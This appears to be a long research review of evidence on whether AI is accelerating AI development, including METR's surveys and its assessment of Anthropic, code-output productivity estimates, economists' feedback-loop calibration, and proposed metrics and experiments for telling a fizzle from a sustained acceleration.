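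METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked them in three questions how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median answer to a question about speed was 3 times.

People can work much faster without achieving much more, because AI makes it easy to do things they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't very important to the project. The researcher does save time, but the calibration has to be based on how much extra research gets done.

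Even the answers about value are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about earlier mistakes in such estimates, reported smaller gains than any other group. In METR's early 2025 experiment, programmers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Seven survey respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and is confident that both exaggerated.

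The fourfold figure comes from an internal survey in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it polled 130 research staff about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. Anthropic still expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases.

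Ryan Greenblatt objects in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fourfold gain can mean three very different things. It could mean that AI is as useful as making every employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could mean that AI is only as useful as having four times as many employees, which helps less because they have to divide up the work. Or it could mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which could be true even if many of those tasks hardly mattered.

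Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast across all their work. If the figure were 4, Greenblatt would expect AI to match human researchers in about two and a half years instead of five. Even then, algorithmic research would go only about 2.15 times as fast, because faster employees would still have the same chips for experiments. Greenblatt's rough formula raises the speed-up in labour to the power of 0.55 and the growth in compute to the power of 0.45.

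### What eight times as much code implies

Code counts don't rely on anyone's impressions. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of their productivity gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies a more than twofold productivity gain for individual researchers.

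The simplest version of the argument assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, their productivity then rises by

8^0.5 = 2.83

The exponent is the share of time researchers spent coding. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, but other values barely change the result. If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would spend less of their time coding as AI sped it up, so AI must have made them much faster at it for their code output to rise eightfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, they would code 23 times as fast, spend 17% of their time on it and be 2.75 times as productive. At 2, they would code 4.8 times as fast, spend 83% of their time on it and be 2.91 times as productive.

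The estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa's central guess is 2.5.

All of this treats a line of AI-written code as equal to a line written by a person. In METR's early 2025 experiment, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the true increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the productivity gain is roughly twofold. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that, because code per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter, when AI was already writing most of it.

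People may also write code that contributes little to research, partly because writing code with AI is fun. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Rush estimates that the real increase in code is about 2.5-fold. Under Kwa's simplest formula, that would make researchers 1.6 times as productive, which is close to Greenblatt's guess.

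Epoch AI, which counts only the most demanding work, found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, merged "very-high-effort" code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on about 8% a year later. Their total output may have risen less than fourfold, because a modest improvement in everyone's output can push many more days over a high cutoff.

### From productivity to ECI points

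The table spreads each estimate over the same 16 ECI points, starting from no AI assistance. The last column uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 because AI assistance doesn't give researchers more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to speed up research less than it speeds up researchers, but they don't adjust their 9% figure for this.

| Estimate | Gain in people's productivity | Gain per ECI point without the adjustment | Gain per ECI point with it |
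|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt for Redwood Research | 1.55-fold | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| METR's survey, highest median for value | 2-fold | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Kwa | 2.5-fold | 5.9% | 3.2% |
| Anthropic's staff | 4-fold | 9% | 4.9% |

The adjusted figures are all below the lowest threshold in the earlier table. This makes it fairly likely that the feedback was too weak on average over the period, even if algorithms were improving much faster than threefold a year.

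The economists' other method of estimating this number supports the same conclusion. It multiplies γ, the value of better AI researchers compared with more of them, by inference's share of research spending. Even at the upper estimate of 0.3 for γ, a 15% gain per point would require inference to take up just over half of all research spending. At the lower estimate of 0.15, it would require more than the whole budget. But the estimates of γ come from much older models, and the formula may understate the value of better models.

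### Is each new model helping more than the last?

All these averages cover the past sixteen ECI points, but an acceleration depends on how much the next point adds. For example, if productivity had risen 1.5-fold over the first ten points and 2.7-fold over the last six, the total would still be fourfold and the average 9% a point, but each of the last six points would have added about 18%. By the economists' method, the loop would already be above the threshold. With Greenblatt's adjustment for compute, the last six points would have added about 9% each, which is enough only if algorithms have been improving at least sixfold a year and effort has only tripled.

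Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has grown since the early GPT models, and the code counts suggest that it has grown steeply in recent months. Anthropic's code output per person more than tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, although some of this code may be of low value.

METR's respondents instead expected the gains from AI to slow. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. That is a rise of 54% in the first year and a forecast rise of 25% in the second. If ECI keeps rising at the same pace, each point would add less than before. But most of the respondents don't work at leading AI companies, and their forecasts may underestimate the next models.

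### What the calibration leaves out

Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort gives the true return to research only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. Suppose the true return is 1 and companies go from tripling their research effort every year to increasing it tenfold. The growth of efficiency will then rise gradually towards tenfold a year. When it has reached fivefold, the calculation gives a return of 0.7 instead of 1 and a threshold of 22% instead of 15%. The method therefore makes the feedback look too weak as an acceleration begins. Cunningham and colleagues plan to measure the return without this assumption.

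The calibration also assumes algorithms improve at the same rate at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. In the formula, those rates give thresholds of 18% and 42%. If past progress depended on increasingly large training runs, the return to research with a fixed number of chips is lower than 1, and the loop is further from sustaining itself than the calibration suggests.

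The loops through revenue and through more efficient inference could make up some of the difference, but the calibration includes neither. If the core loop has a strength of 0.56, these two would have to add 0.44 for progress to accelerate by itself.

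## Has progress at Anthropic accelerated, and did METR find a bottleneck?

The economists' calibration relies on published figures, most of them from spring 2026 or earlier. METR has since studied unpublished Anthropic data. On 5 November 2026, it concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was now the main reason. It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is the strongest evidence so far against an early fizzle, but Anthropic kept most of the supporting detail secret.

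### What METR saw

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on headcount, training compute and AI use. METR's own list of evidence, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

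*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the analysis but did not pay it. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

Before publication, Anthropic could remove anything not already public. It removed important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying that such details could help other developers accelerate. The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful for improving the economists' calibration.

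The secret evidence may not be conclusive either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it.

### Twice the old pace, with wide margins

Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well-specified if a program or a language model can grade the result. METR would not have been surprised by a pace 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

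The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated both released and unreleased models by when they became available to most Anthropic employees. It found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

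In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user who redrew METR's graph puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15. If five points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, the horizon used to double about every four months and now doubles about every two.

The estimate depends heavily on the unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, it was about 1.7 before METR added the newest ones. From the public models alone, a reader could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

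The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative assumptions. Brinsa reports that METR found most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate for Anthropic fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

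METR's overall judgement of "about twice" therefore rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. The public evidence makes an acceleration likely but supports a doubling less strongly. METR does not seem to have sought this result, since Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

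### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the pace has doubled, this means that without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative to AI as an explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Other explanations remain. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share of the acceleration. Tadepalli's estimate that this share is less than half also remains possible, because it accounts for growth in research compute, and METR's confident statement is only about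 training compute.

AI has mostly contributed by helping people. One researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so staff skipped some experiments. With AI's help, they now try far more ideas. METR understands that AI can't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Even if METR is right about AI's share, the feedback loop could be too weak to sustain itself. Such a loop can still raise the pace of progress and keep it higher while staff and chips keep growing. If AI has raised Anthropic's pace from 1.2 to 2, a loop strength of 0.4 would be enough to explain the increase, which is lower than the 0.56 in the economists' calibration. However, the loop's effect builds gradually, and Anthropic's pace roughly doubled within a year, so either the loop is stronger than 0.4 or AI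 also gave research a large one-time boost.

Davidson treats METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. Doubts about AI's role in the speed-up don't remove all of the evidence for an explosion. If AI added little labour, Anthropic must have got more progress out of each unit of research effort than expected, and a higher return to research also strengthens the feedback loop that would drive an explosion.

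### What METR found about bottlenecks

According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Lorica describes the finding more narrowly, saying METR saw no obvious bottlenecks "over the next year". Chan and Huamani cite compute and data as examples of restrictions that METR did not find to be holding Anthropic back.

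Because Anthropic redacted the analysis, outsiders don't know how METR tested for each bottleneck or how far away it thought the nearest one was. For example, a company could have enough chips for twice as many AI researchers but not for ten times as many, and "no obvious bottleneck" would still be accurate in the first year.

A year is a long time at the current pace, since another 29 points would be a bigger gain than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the public index. But many of the bottlenecks in earlier sections would take longer than a year to appear. For example, training runs could outgrow the supply of chips in six to twelve years, and a shortage of compute for experiments gets worse as AI labour multiplies.

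The finding is also about a company whose supply of chips is growing quickly. A software intelligence explosion would have to continue with a fixed number of chips, a condition Anthropic has never had to work under. Progress can also fizzle without a bottleneck, if ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. METR's observation about diminishing returns is some evidence against this, but it rules out only strong diminishing returns.

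### Why doubled progress implies much more than doubled labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra infers how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. She did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her argument starts from the fact that effective compute depends on both training compute and algorithms.

Suppose Anthropic used to gain 15 points a year, half from more training compute and half from better algorithms. The pace then doubles to 30 points, but compute still contributes 7.5, so algorithms have to contribute 22.5, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to contribute 10 of the 15 points, they have to contribute 25, or 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

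Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally and that their elasticity of substitution is 1. Under these assumptions, multiplying labour by four only doubles research effort, and multiplying it by nine triples it. AI therefore has to make labour 4 to 9 times as productive for algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast without extra growth in compute.

The table applies the same method to other values in METR's range, assuming that AI caused the whole acceleration.

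| Overall pace of progress | Labour uplift if algorithms supplied half of earlier progress | Labour uplift if they supplied two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times the old pace | 2.6-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 1.4 times | 3.2-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 2 times | 9-fold | 6.3-fold |
| 3 times | 25-fold | 16-fold |

The uplift is therefore much less certain than the pace. If the true figure is 1.4, which METR got with all developers' models, AI needs to make labour only about three times as productive.

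The results also depend on how easily labour can replace compute. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, tripling research effort through labour alone takes about 14 times as much labour instead of 9, and at 0.7 it takes 26 times as much. Below about 0.6, no amount of labour is enough. A tripling would therefore be even stronger evidence than a doubling against a severe shortage of compute for experiments.

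### Why the uplift has to keep growing

Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, Anthropic could offset the loss of easy ideas by hiring people and buying chips. Sustaining a faster pace requires research effort to grow faster too, and hiring can't provide that growth. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising to stop progress from slowing again.

Suppose research effort and algorithmic efficiency both used to triple every year, as in the economists' calibration, and AI then doubles the pace, so that efficiency grows ninefold a year. Effort must also grow ninefold a year. Chips for experiments still only triple, so labour has to grow 27-fold, because the square root of 27 × 3 is 9. Staff numbers triple, so AI has to supply the remaining factor of nine. An AI uplift that starts at fourfold has to reach tenfold after five months and 36-fold after a year.

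Cotra's own guess is also about tenfold by now, after several months of faster progress, though it could be much more or much less. Cotra compares this uplift to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same speed-up.

Anthropic's staff report something similar. In informal Slack emoji polls in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treats this as very loose evidence. In the spring, staff had reported a fourfold speedup, while Greenblatt estimated the true figure at about 1.55 and Kwa at about 2.5. If staff now exaggerate by the same proportion, the true speedup is between 5 and 7.5 times. By the method in the table, that would initially raise the pace of progress to 1.6 to 2.2 times the old pace, but might not be enough to keep it there.

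The reported figure rose from 4 to 12 in about six months, which matches the ninefold yearly growth that the example requires. The two polls used different methods, so the match could easily be a coincidence. AECI would have risen by about 14 points in that time, so the reported figure grew by about 8% per point. This is below the 15% threshold in the economists' calibration, even before accounting for labour being only one part of research effort. Anthropic could therefore hold its doubled pace while its staff and chips keep growing, and still fall short of an acceleration that sustains itself without that growth.

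Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds instead, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It compounds only if each improvement in the models raises the uplift enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of research. If the uplift stayed at tenfold, the acceleration would fizzle out, with the pace gradually falling back towards the old one.

Money could also limit the uplift. *dprkay's Shortform* estimates that the OpenAI researchers who use AI most doubled their spending on it between 10 July and 15 August. Even if OpenAI's real cost is a tenth of the price it charges customers, the company could afford only a few more doublings. More capable or cheaper models could raise the uplift without higher spending.

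### Was it a one-off gain from reinforcement learning?

A new training method can speed up AI progress even if better AI isn't speeding up research. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the pace of progress had changed by fitting eight kinds of curve to past scores and checking how well each predicted later ones. It found an acceleration in ECI, in METR's time horizons and in an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines best described all three, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores jumped once with the arrival of reasoning models, then rose two to three times as fast as before.

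A good fit with two straight lines suggests that progress sped up once and then continued at a steady rate. If feedback were compounding, a curve that kept getting steeper should eventually fit better. But several such curves also fit individual measures well, so the test doesn't rule out compounding. The test was also done too early to cover most of 2026.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration and fitted a single straight line. The other three consist largely of programming and mathematics, where companies can use reinforcement learning most easily, so progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

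In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, the author applied this explanation to Anthropic after METR published its assessment. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when reasoning models appeared in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Each company's pace has therefore doubled once, and neither's has quadrupled. The author asks why Anthropic's speedup wouldn't be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

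OpenAI's record makes this objection serious. Its researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if agents had caused Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI should have sped up a second time. Its best public models gained 16 ECI points in the thirteen months to September 2026, about Anthropic's old rate. But until June, OpenAI's agents worked less than one eight-hour day for each human workday, so most of their effect may not have reached a released model by September. Anthropic had also released a reasoning model in February 2025, well before its scores began to rise faster.

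METR and nostalgebraist both think factors other than AI were important in late 2025, but they disagree about whether AI has since become the main cause of the acceleration. METR says it has, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. If reinforcement learning is still the main cause, the acceleration could be temporary. According to *dprkay's Shortform*, reinforcement learning may already use so much of the training compute that companies can't double its share again.

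The same author also read METR's graph as a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, which fits the data quite well. If Mythos was better partly because Anthropic trained a larger model, the jump might not repeat every year. METR's statement about training compute may rule out only faster growth over the whole period, not one unusually large run. But a jump alone can't explain the lasting acceleration of about 60% in this reading. The author guesses that Anthropic was moving at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice its old pace, which would mean the acceleration is still under way.

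### Saturated tests and a slow baseline

Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation, meaning that the best models already solve nearly all of the tasks. If one model solves 95% of a test and its successor solves 97%, the successor may be slightly better or far better, depending on how hard the last few tasks are. Calculating the index requires an assumption about how much better it is, and small differences in that assumption can change the measured acceleration a lot. This makes the estimate less reliable, but the error could go in either direction.

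METR's own tests have a similar problem. In its capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR reports that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. METR ran its own evaluations, so Anthropic's figures are not the only evidence of rapid progress. But progress can be rapid without accelerating, and harder measurement makes it more difficult to tell whether it is accelerating.

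METR also raises the possibility that Anthropic's acceleration looks bigger than it is because the earlier period was unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace were 20 points a year instead of 15, the current pace of 29 would be 1.45 times as fast, close to the factor of 1.4 in METR's analysis of all developers. Anthropic may have fallen behind in 2024 and early 2025, then caught up by adopting methods that had already worked elsewhere.

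However, catching up can explain fast progress only for a while. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI and now leads the industry, so it has nobody left to copy. If its scores keep rising by 29 points a year, a slow start in 2024 will explain less and less of that progress.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the extra speed is plausibly due to AI. This is a stricter comparison than METR's, which used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra still reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

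Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

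METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold, and it says the public report understated the acceleration. People outside Anthropic could therefore have learned several months late how fast the company was progressing.

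Shortly before METR published, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated in an amended securities filing that it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The statement is therefore mainly a forecast, but the people who made it can see the data that METR had to leave out. It is hard to say which way the filing might be biased, because investors may welcome news of rapid progress but can also sue over false statements.

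## What evidence would tell a fizzle from sustained acceleration?

For the first few months, an acceleration that is fizzling out looks almost the same as one that will sustain itself. Suppose AI has just sped up a company's research so that algorithmic efficiency grows ninefold a year instead of threefold, and staff and chips stay fixed from then on. The table compares a total elasticity of 0.7, at which progress immediately starts to slow, with one of 1.2, at which it keeps speeding up. It converts efficiency into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) using the economists' calibration, in which a tenfold gain adds 15 points.

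| Months since the speed-up | Gain in efficiency at 0.7 | Gain in efficiency at 1.2 | ECI points gained at 0.7 | ECI points gained at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7-fold | 1.8-fold | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 2.6-fold | 3.5-fold | 6 | 8 |
| 12 | 5.4-fold | 18-fold | 11 | 19 |
| 18 | 10-fold | 220-fold | 15 | 35 |

After six months, the gap is only two points. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's recent pace, 1.5 to 2.8 times the old one, corresponds to a gain of 11 to 21 points in six months, a range five times as wide as the gap. After a year, the gap is eight points, still less than the uncertainty. Scores from more models would narrow the interval, so a year and a half of data might be enough.

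A single unusual training run can also hide the difference, since doubling a run's compute adds about 4.5 points. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, faced this problem in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared to bring six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index. Todd considered four explanations:

- The score was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after falling behind.
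- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusual amount, which it couldn't keep doing. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests a much larger model.
- AI was learning general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that help with tasks of any length.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers far more productive.

Todd found the first two explanations most plausible. METR later found a faster trend, which makes a fluke less likely, but each of the other explanations could still account for part of that trend.

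### Growing inputs can hide a weak loop

In reality, staff and chips keep growing, which makes the two paths even harder to tell apart. Suppose both triple every year, the total elasticity is 0.7 (0.4 from self-feedback and 0.3 from the core loop), and 1% more of every research input raises the rate of improvement by 0.6%. Efficiency then keeps growing ninefold a year for as long as the inputs keep tripling.

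AI progress can be fast and steady even if the feedback loop from AI to AI research is much too weak to sustain an acceleration. Evidence of sustained acceleration would be a rate of progress that keeps rising by more than growth in research inputs can explain. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how quickly a company's research inputs are growing.

### Signs of each kind of fizzle

If progress slows, the cause matters, because a company can relieve some shortages more easily than others. The table covers Whitfill and Cunningham's six reasons, with the four bottlenecks first.

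| Possible cause | What a fizzle would look like | What would count against it | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | More AI labour brings few extra improvements, but more chips for experiments bring many | Improvements keep pace with AI labour while chips for experiments stay fixed | AI companies |
| Inference compute | Adding AI researchers means cutting experiments or training | Cheaper inference keeps expanding the AI workforce, and the extra researchers keep finding improvements | AI companies |
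| Training compute | New algorithms help only in ever larger runs | Models of fixed training compute improve faster and faster | AI companies, and academics for small runs |
| Data | Each generation of AI-made data adds less than the last | Models learn unfamiliar skills from fewer and fewer examples | AI companies and data suppliers; outsiders can test finished models |
| Help with only some algorithms | Each new model brings a burst of improvements, then a plateau, mostly in code that is easy to test | AI finds major improvements in architectures and training methods too | AI companies, and organisers of public contests |
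| Help with only AI research | Coding and maths scores accelerate while messier work does not | Work that is hard to grade speeds up as well | Independent testers, customers and statistical agencies |

Progress can accelerate despite a shortage, so a shortage alone doesn't indicate a fizzle. In 2024, one researcher told Forethought about a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, and progress has sped up since. It is more useful to see how progress changes when a company adds more of one input. If progress recovers when the company gets more chips for experiments, but not when it runs more agents, experiments were the bottleneck.

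Only the last row depends mostly on data that outsiders can collect. Todd suggests watching AI companies' revenue, which is harder to game than a benchmark, and the price of renting chips, which should rise towards the value of the work AI can do on them. The rental price had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose 30% in four months in early 2026. But it could rise either because AI is broadly useful or because a few uses, such as coding, are very profitable, and a higher price also makes experiments more expensive.

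### What the economists ask companies to publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would most improve their calibration, mainly how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending is divided between inputs, and how much AI contributes directly to research.

To measure efficiency, they ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, including compute used after pretraining. They would also like efficiency measured at several scales, to separate algorithms that help at every scale from those that need large runs.

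The spending figures would show how fast research effort is growing. Growth in staff also matters, but public headcounts include people who do no research, so the economists ask for staff numbers by seniority and role. Alternatively, a company could publish its total research spending with an index of the prices it pays. If spending quadrupled while those prices fell by a fifth on average, research effort grew fivefold. No standard price index works for this, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages don't.

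AI's contribution is the least known of the three. One possible measure is the share of technical advances that AI produces. Suppose this share is 10% with one model and 25% with a successor five ECI points better, while people produce as many advances as before. The total has risen by 20%, or about 4% a point, far below the 15% threshold in the calibration. To reach the threshold, AI's share would have had to rise to more than half. In practice the calculation would be less exact, because AI may take over work that people would otherwise have done, and counting advances would give a small speed-up the same weight as a new architecture.

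According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic has published a comparison of Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This is useful evidence about research judgement, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

The economists would ideally run a randomised trial to measure the benefit of extra capability. A company could give half its researchers the newest model and the other half a model that scores five points lower. At the threshold, the first group would be about twice as productive, a difference large enough to detect.

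Companies have a strong reason to keep some of these numbers secret, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's November assessment showed. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information. Such an arrangement lets an outside reviewer announce that a company has crossed a threshold without publishing the figures, although readers have to trust the reviewer's judgement.

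### Testing whether labour can replace chips

Whitfill and Wu reach opposite conclusions about how easily research labour can replace experimental compute, depending on how they measure compute. A company could resolve much of this uncertainty by randomly varying how many researchers and how much compute each of its teams gets. If teams with many researchers and little compute did nearly as well as teams with plenty of both, a shortage of experiments would be unlikely to stop an acceleration.

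Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, so they suggest two cheaper versions. One uses AI agents in place of people. The other asks research managers how much more progress they would make with:

- twice the researchers and the same compute
- twice the compute and the same researchers
- twice as much of both

If the elasticity of substitution is 1, the gain from the third change should equal the product of the gains from the first two. If the elasticity is lower, the gain from the third should exceed that product.

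A doubling is too small a change to show what the elasticity is. In the economists' standard formula with equal weights, doubling the number of researchers would raise research effort by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5, by 39% if it is 0.8 and by 41% if it is 1. No manager can guess that precisely. Surveys of AI company staff have also proved unreliable. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it concluded that a staff survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

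The version with AI agents is more promising, partly because it costs less. A company might be able to give a team a thousand times as many agents, which it couldn't do with people. At that scale, the three elasticities imply that research effort would rise 2-fold, 8-fold and 32-fold. The test would also use the kind of labour that would drive an acceleration. If extra agents achieved little, they might be duplicating each other's work rather than waiting for chips, so the company would have to vary the number of chips too to tell which.

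### Why better statistics won't be enough

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made a broader case for such tests in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They estimated how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, using the number of published papers to measure effort. The central estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models were all above 1, the level at which feedback could become explosive. But the ranges were so wide that the true values could easily be below 1.

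They doubt that better statistics could narrow these ranges much. Counts of papers about language models miss ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in transformers, which draw heavily on work in image recognition. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's staff and compute, leaves out academic research that OpenAI built on. Researchers also have only an average growth rate for software efficiency and lack a detailed record of how it changed.

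The choice of model matters just as much, because the same data can support an explosion or a fizzle. If labour can partly replace compute and compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, holding the number of chips fixed cuts all their estimates to a third of their value, which puts them all below 1.

Besides randomizing compute budgets, Ho and Whitfill propose testing how much software progress comes from better data, and whether algorithms discovered in small training runs also work in large ones. Dwarkesh Patel's website has since published a version of the data experiment for very small models. Testing whether algorithms scale is harder, because it eventually requires paying for a run as large as the leading companies'. Ho and Whitfill therefore don't expect experiments to settle the whole question.

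### Tracking automation inside companies

Experiments take time to arrange, but companies already record much of the data outsiders would need to follow an acceleration. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics, many of which concern how well people can oversee automated research. These four are the most relevant to whether an acceleration is fizzling out.

| Metric | How a company would measure it | Feasibility | Commercial sensitivity |
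|---|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given test score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Researchers' time | Software that sorts the activity on their screens into categories | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Use of compute | Amounts going to training, experiments, AI researchers and customers | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | High | Moderate |

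Each of these measures can mislead on its own. A rising capital share could mean that AI is replacing researchers, but it could also mean that the company is training a bigger model or that chips have become more expensive. The breakdown of compute would help distinguish these explanations. Compute efficiency can improve quickly while capabilities approach a ceiling. For example, the compute needed to score 50% on a test might fall every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%.

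Headcount, another of the 14, is especially easy to misread. A falling number of researchers would suggest automation, but the number could also rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable while they still do the tasks that limit overall progress. Continued hiring is therefore weak evidence of a fizzle.

Chan and colleagues warn that many of these metrics record automation only after it has happened and could miss the most important change. AI might do nearly all of the research while progress still depended on people to set its direction. The metrics would then show a lot of automation but little acceleration, which would look much like a fizzle. If AI later learned to set the direction too, progress could speed up dramatically even though the metrics would hardly change.

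They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of the sensitive metrics, with perhaps only industry totals published. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide an acceleration at a single company. Companies might also understate how much they have automated if they fear regulation, so independent groups would need to check the figures.

### Have public discoveries sped up?

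If AI is speeding up research in general, the public record of discoveries should show it. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used AI agents to gather and analyse every series of discoveries they could find, looking for a change of slope around January 2026. They present the results in METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) and warn that some mistakes probably remain.

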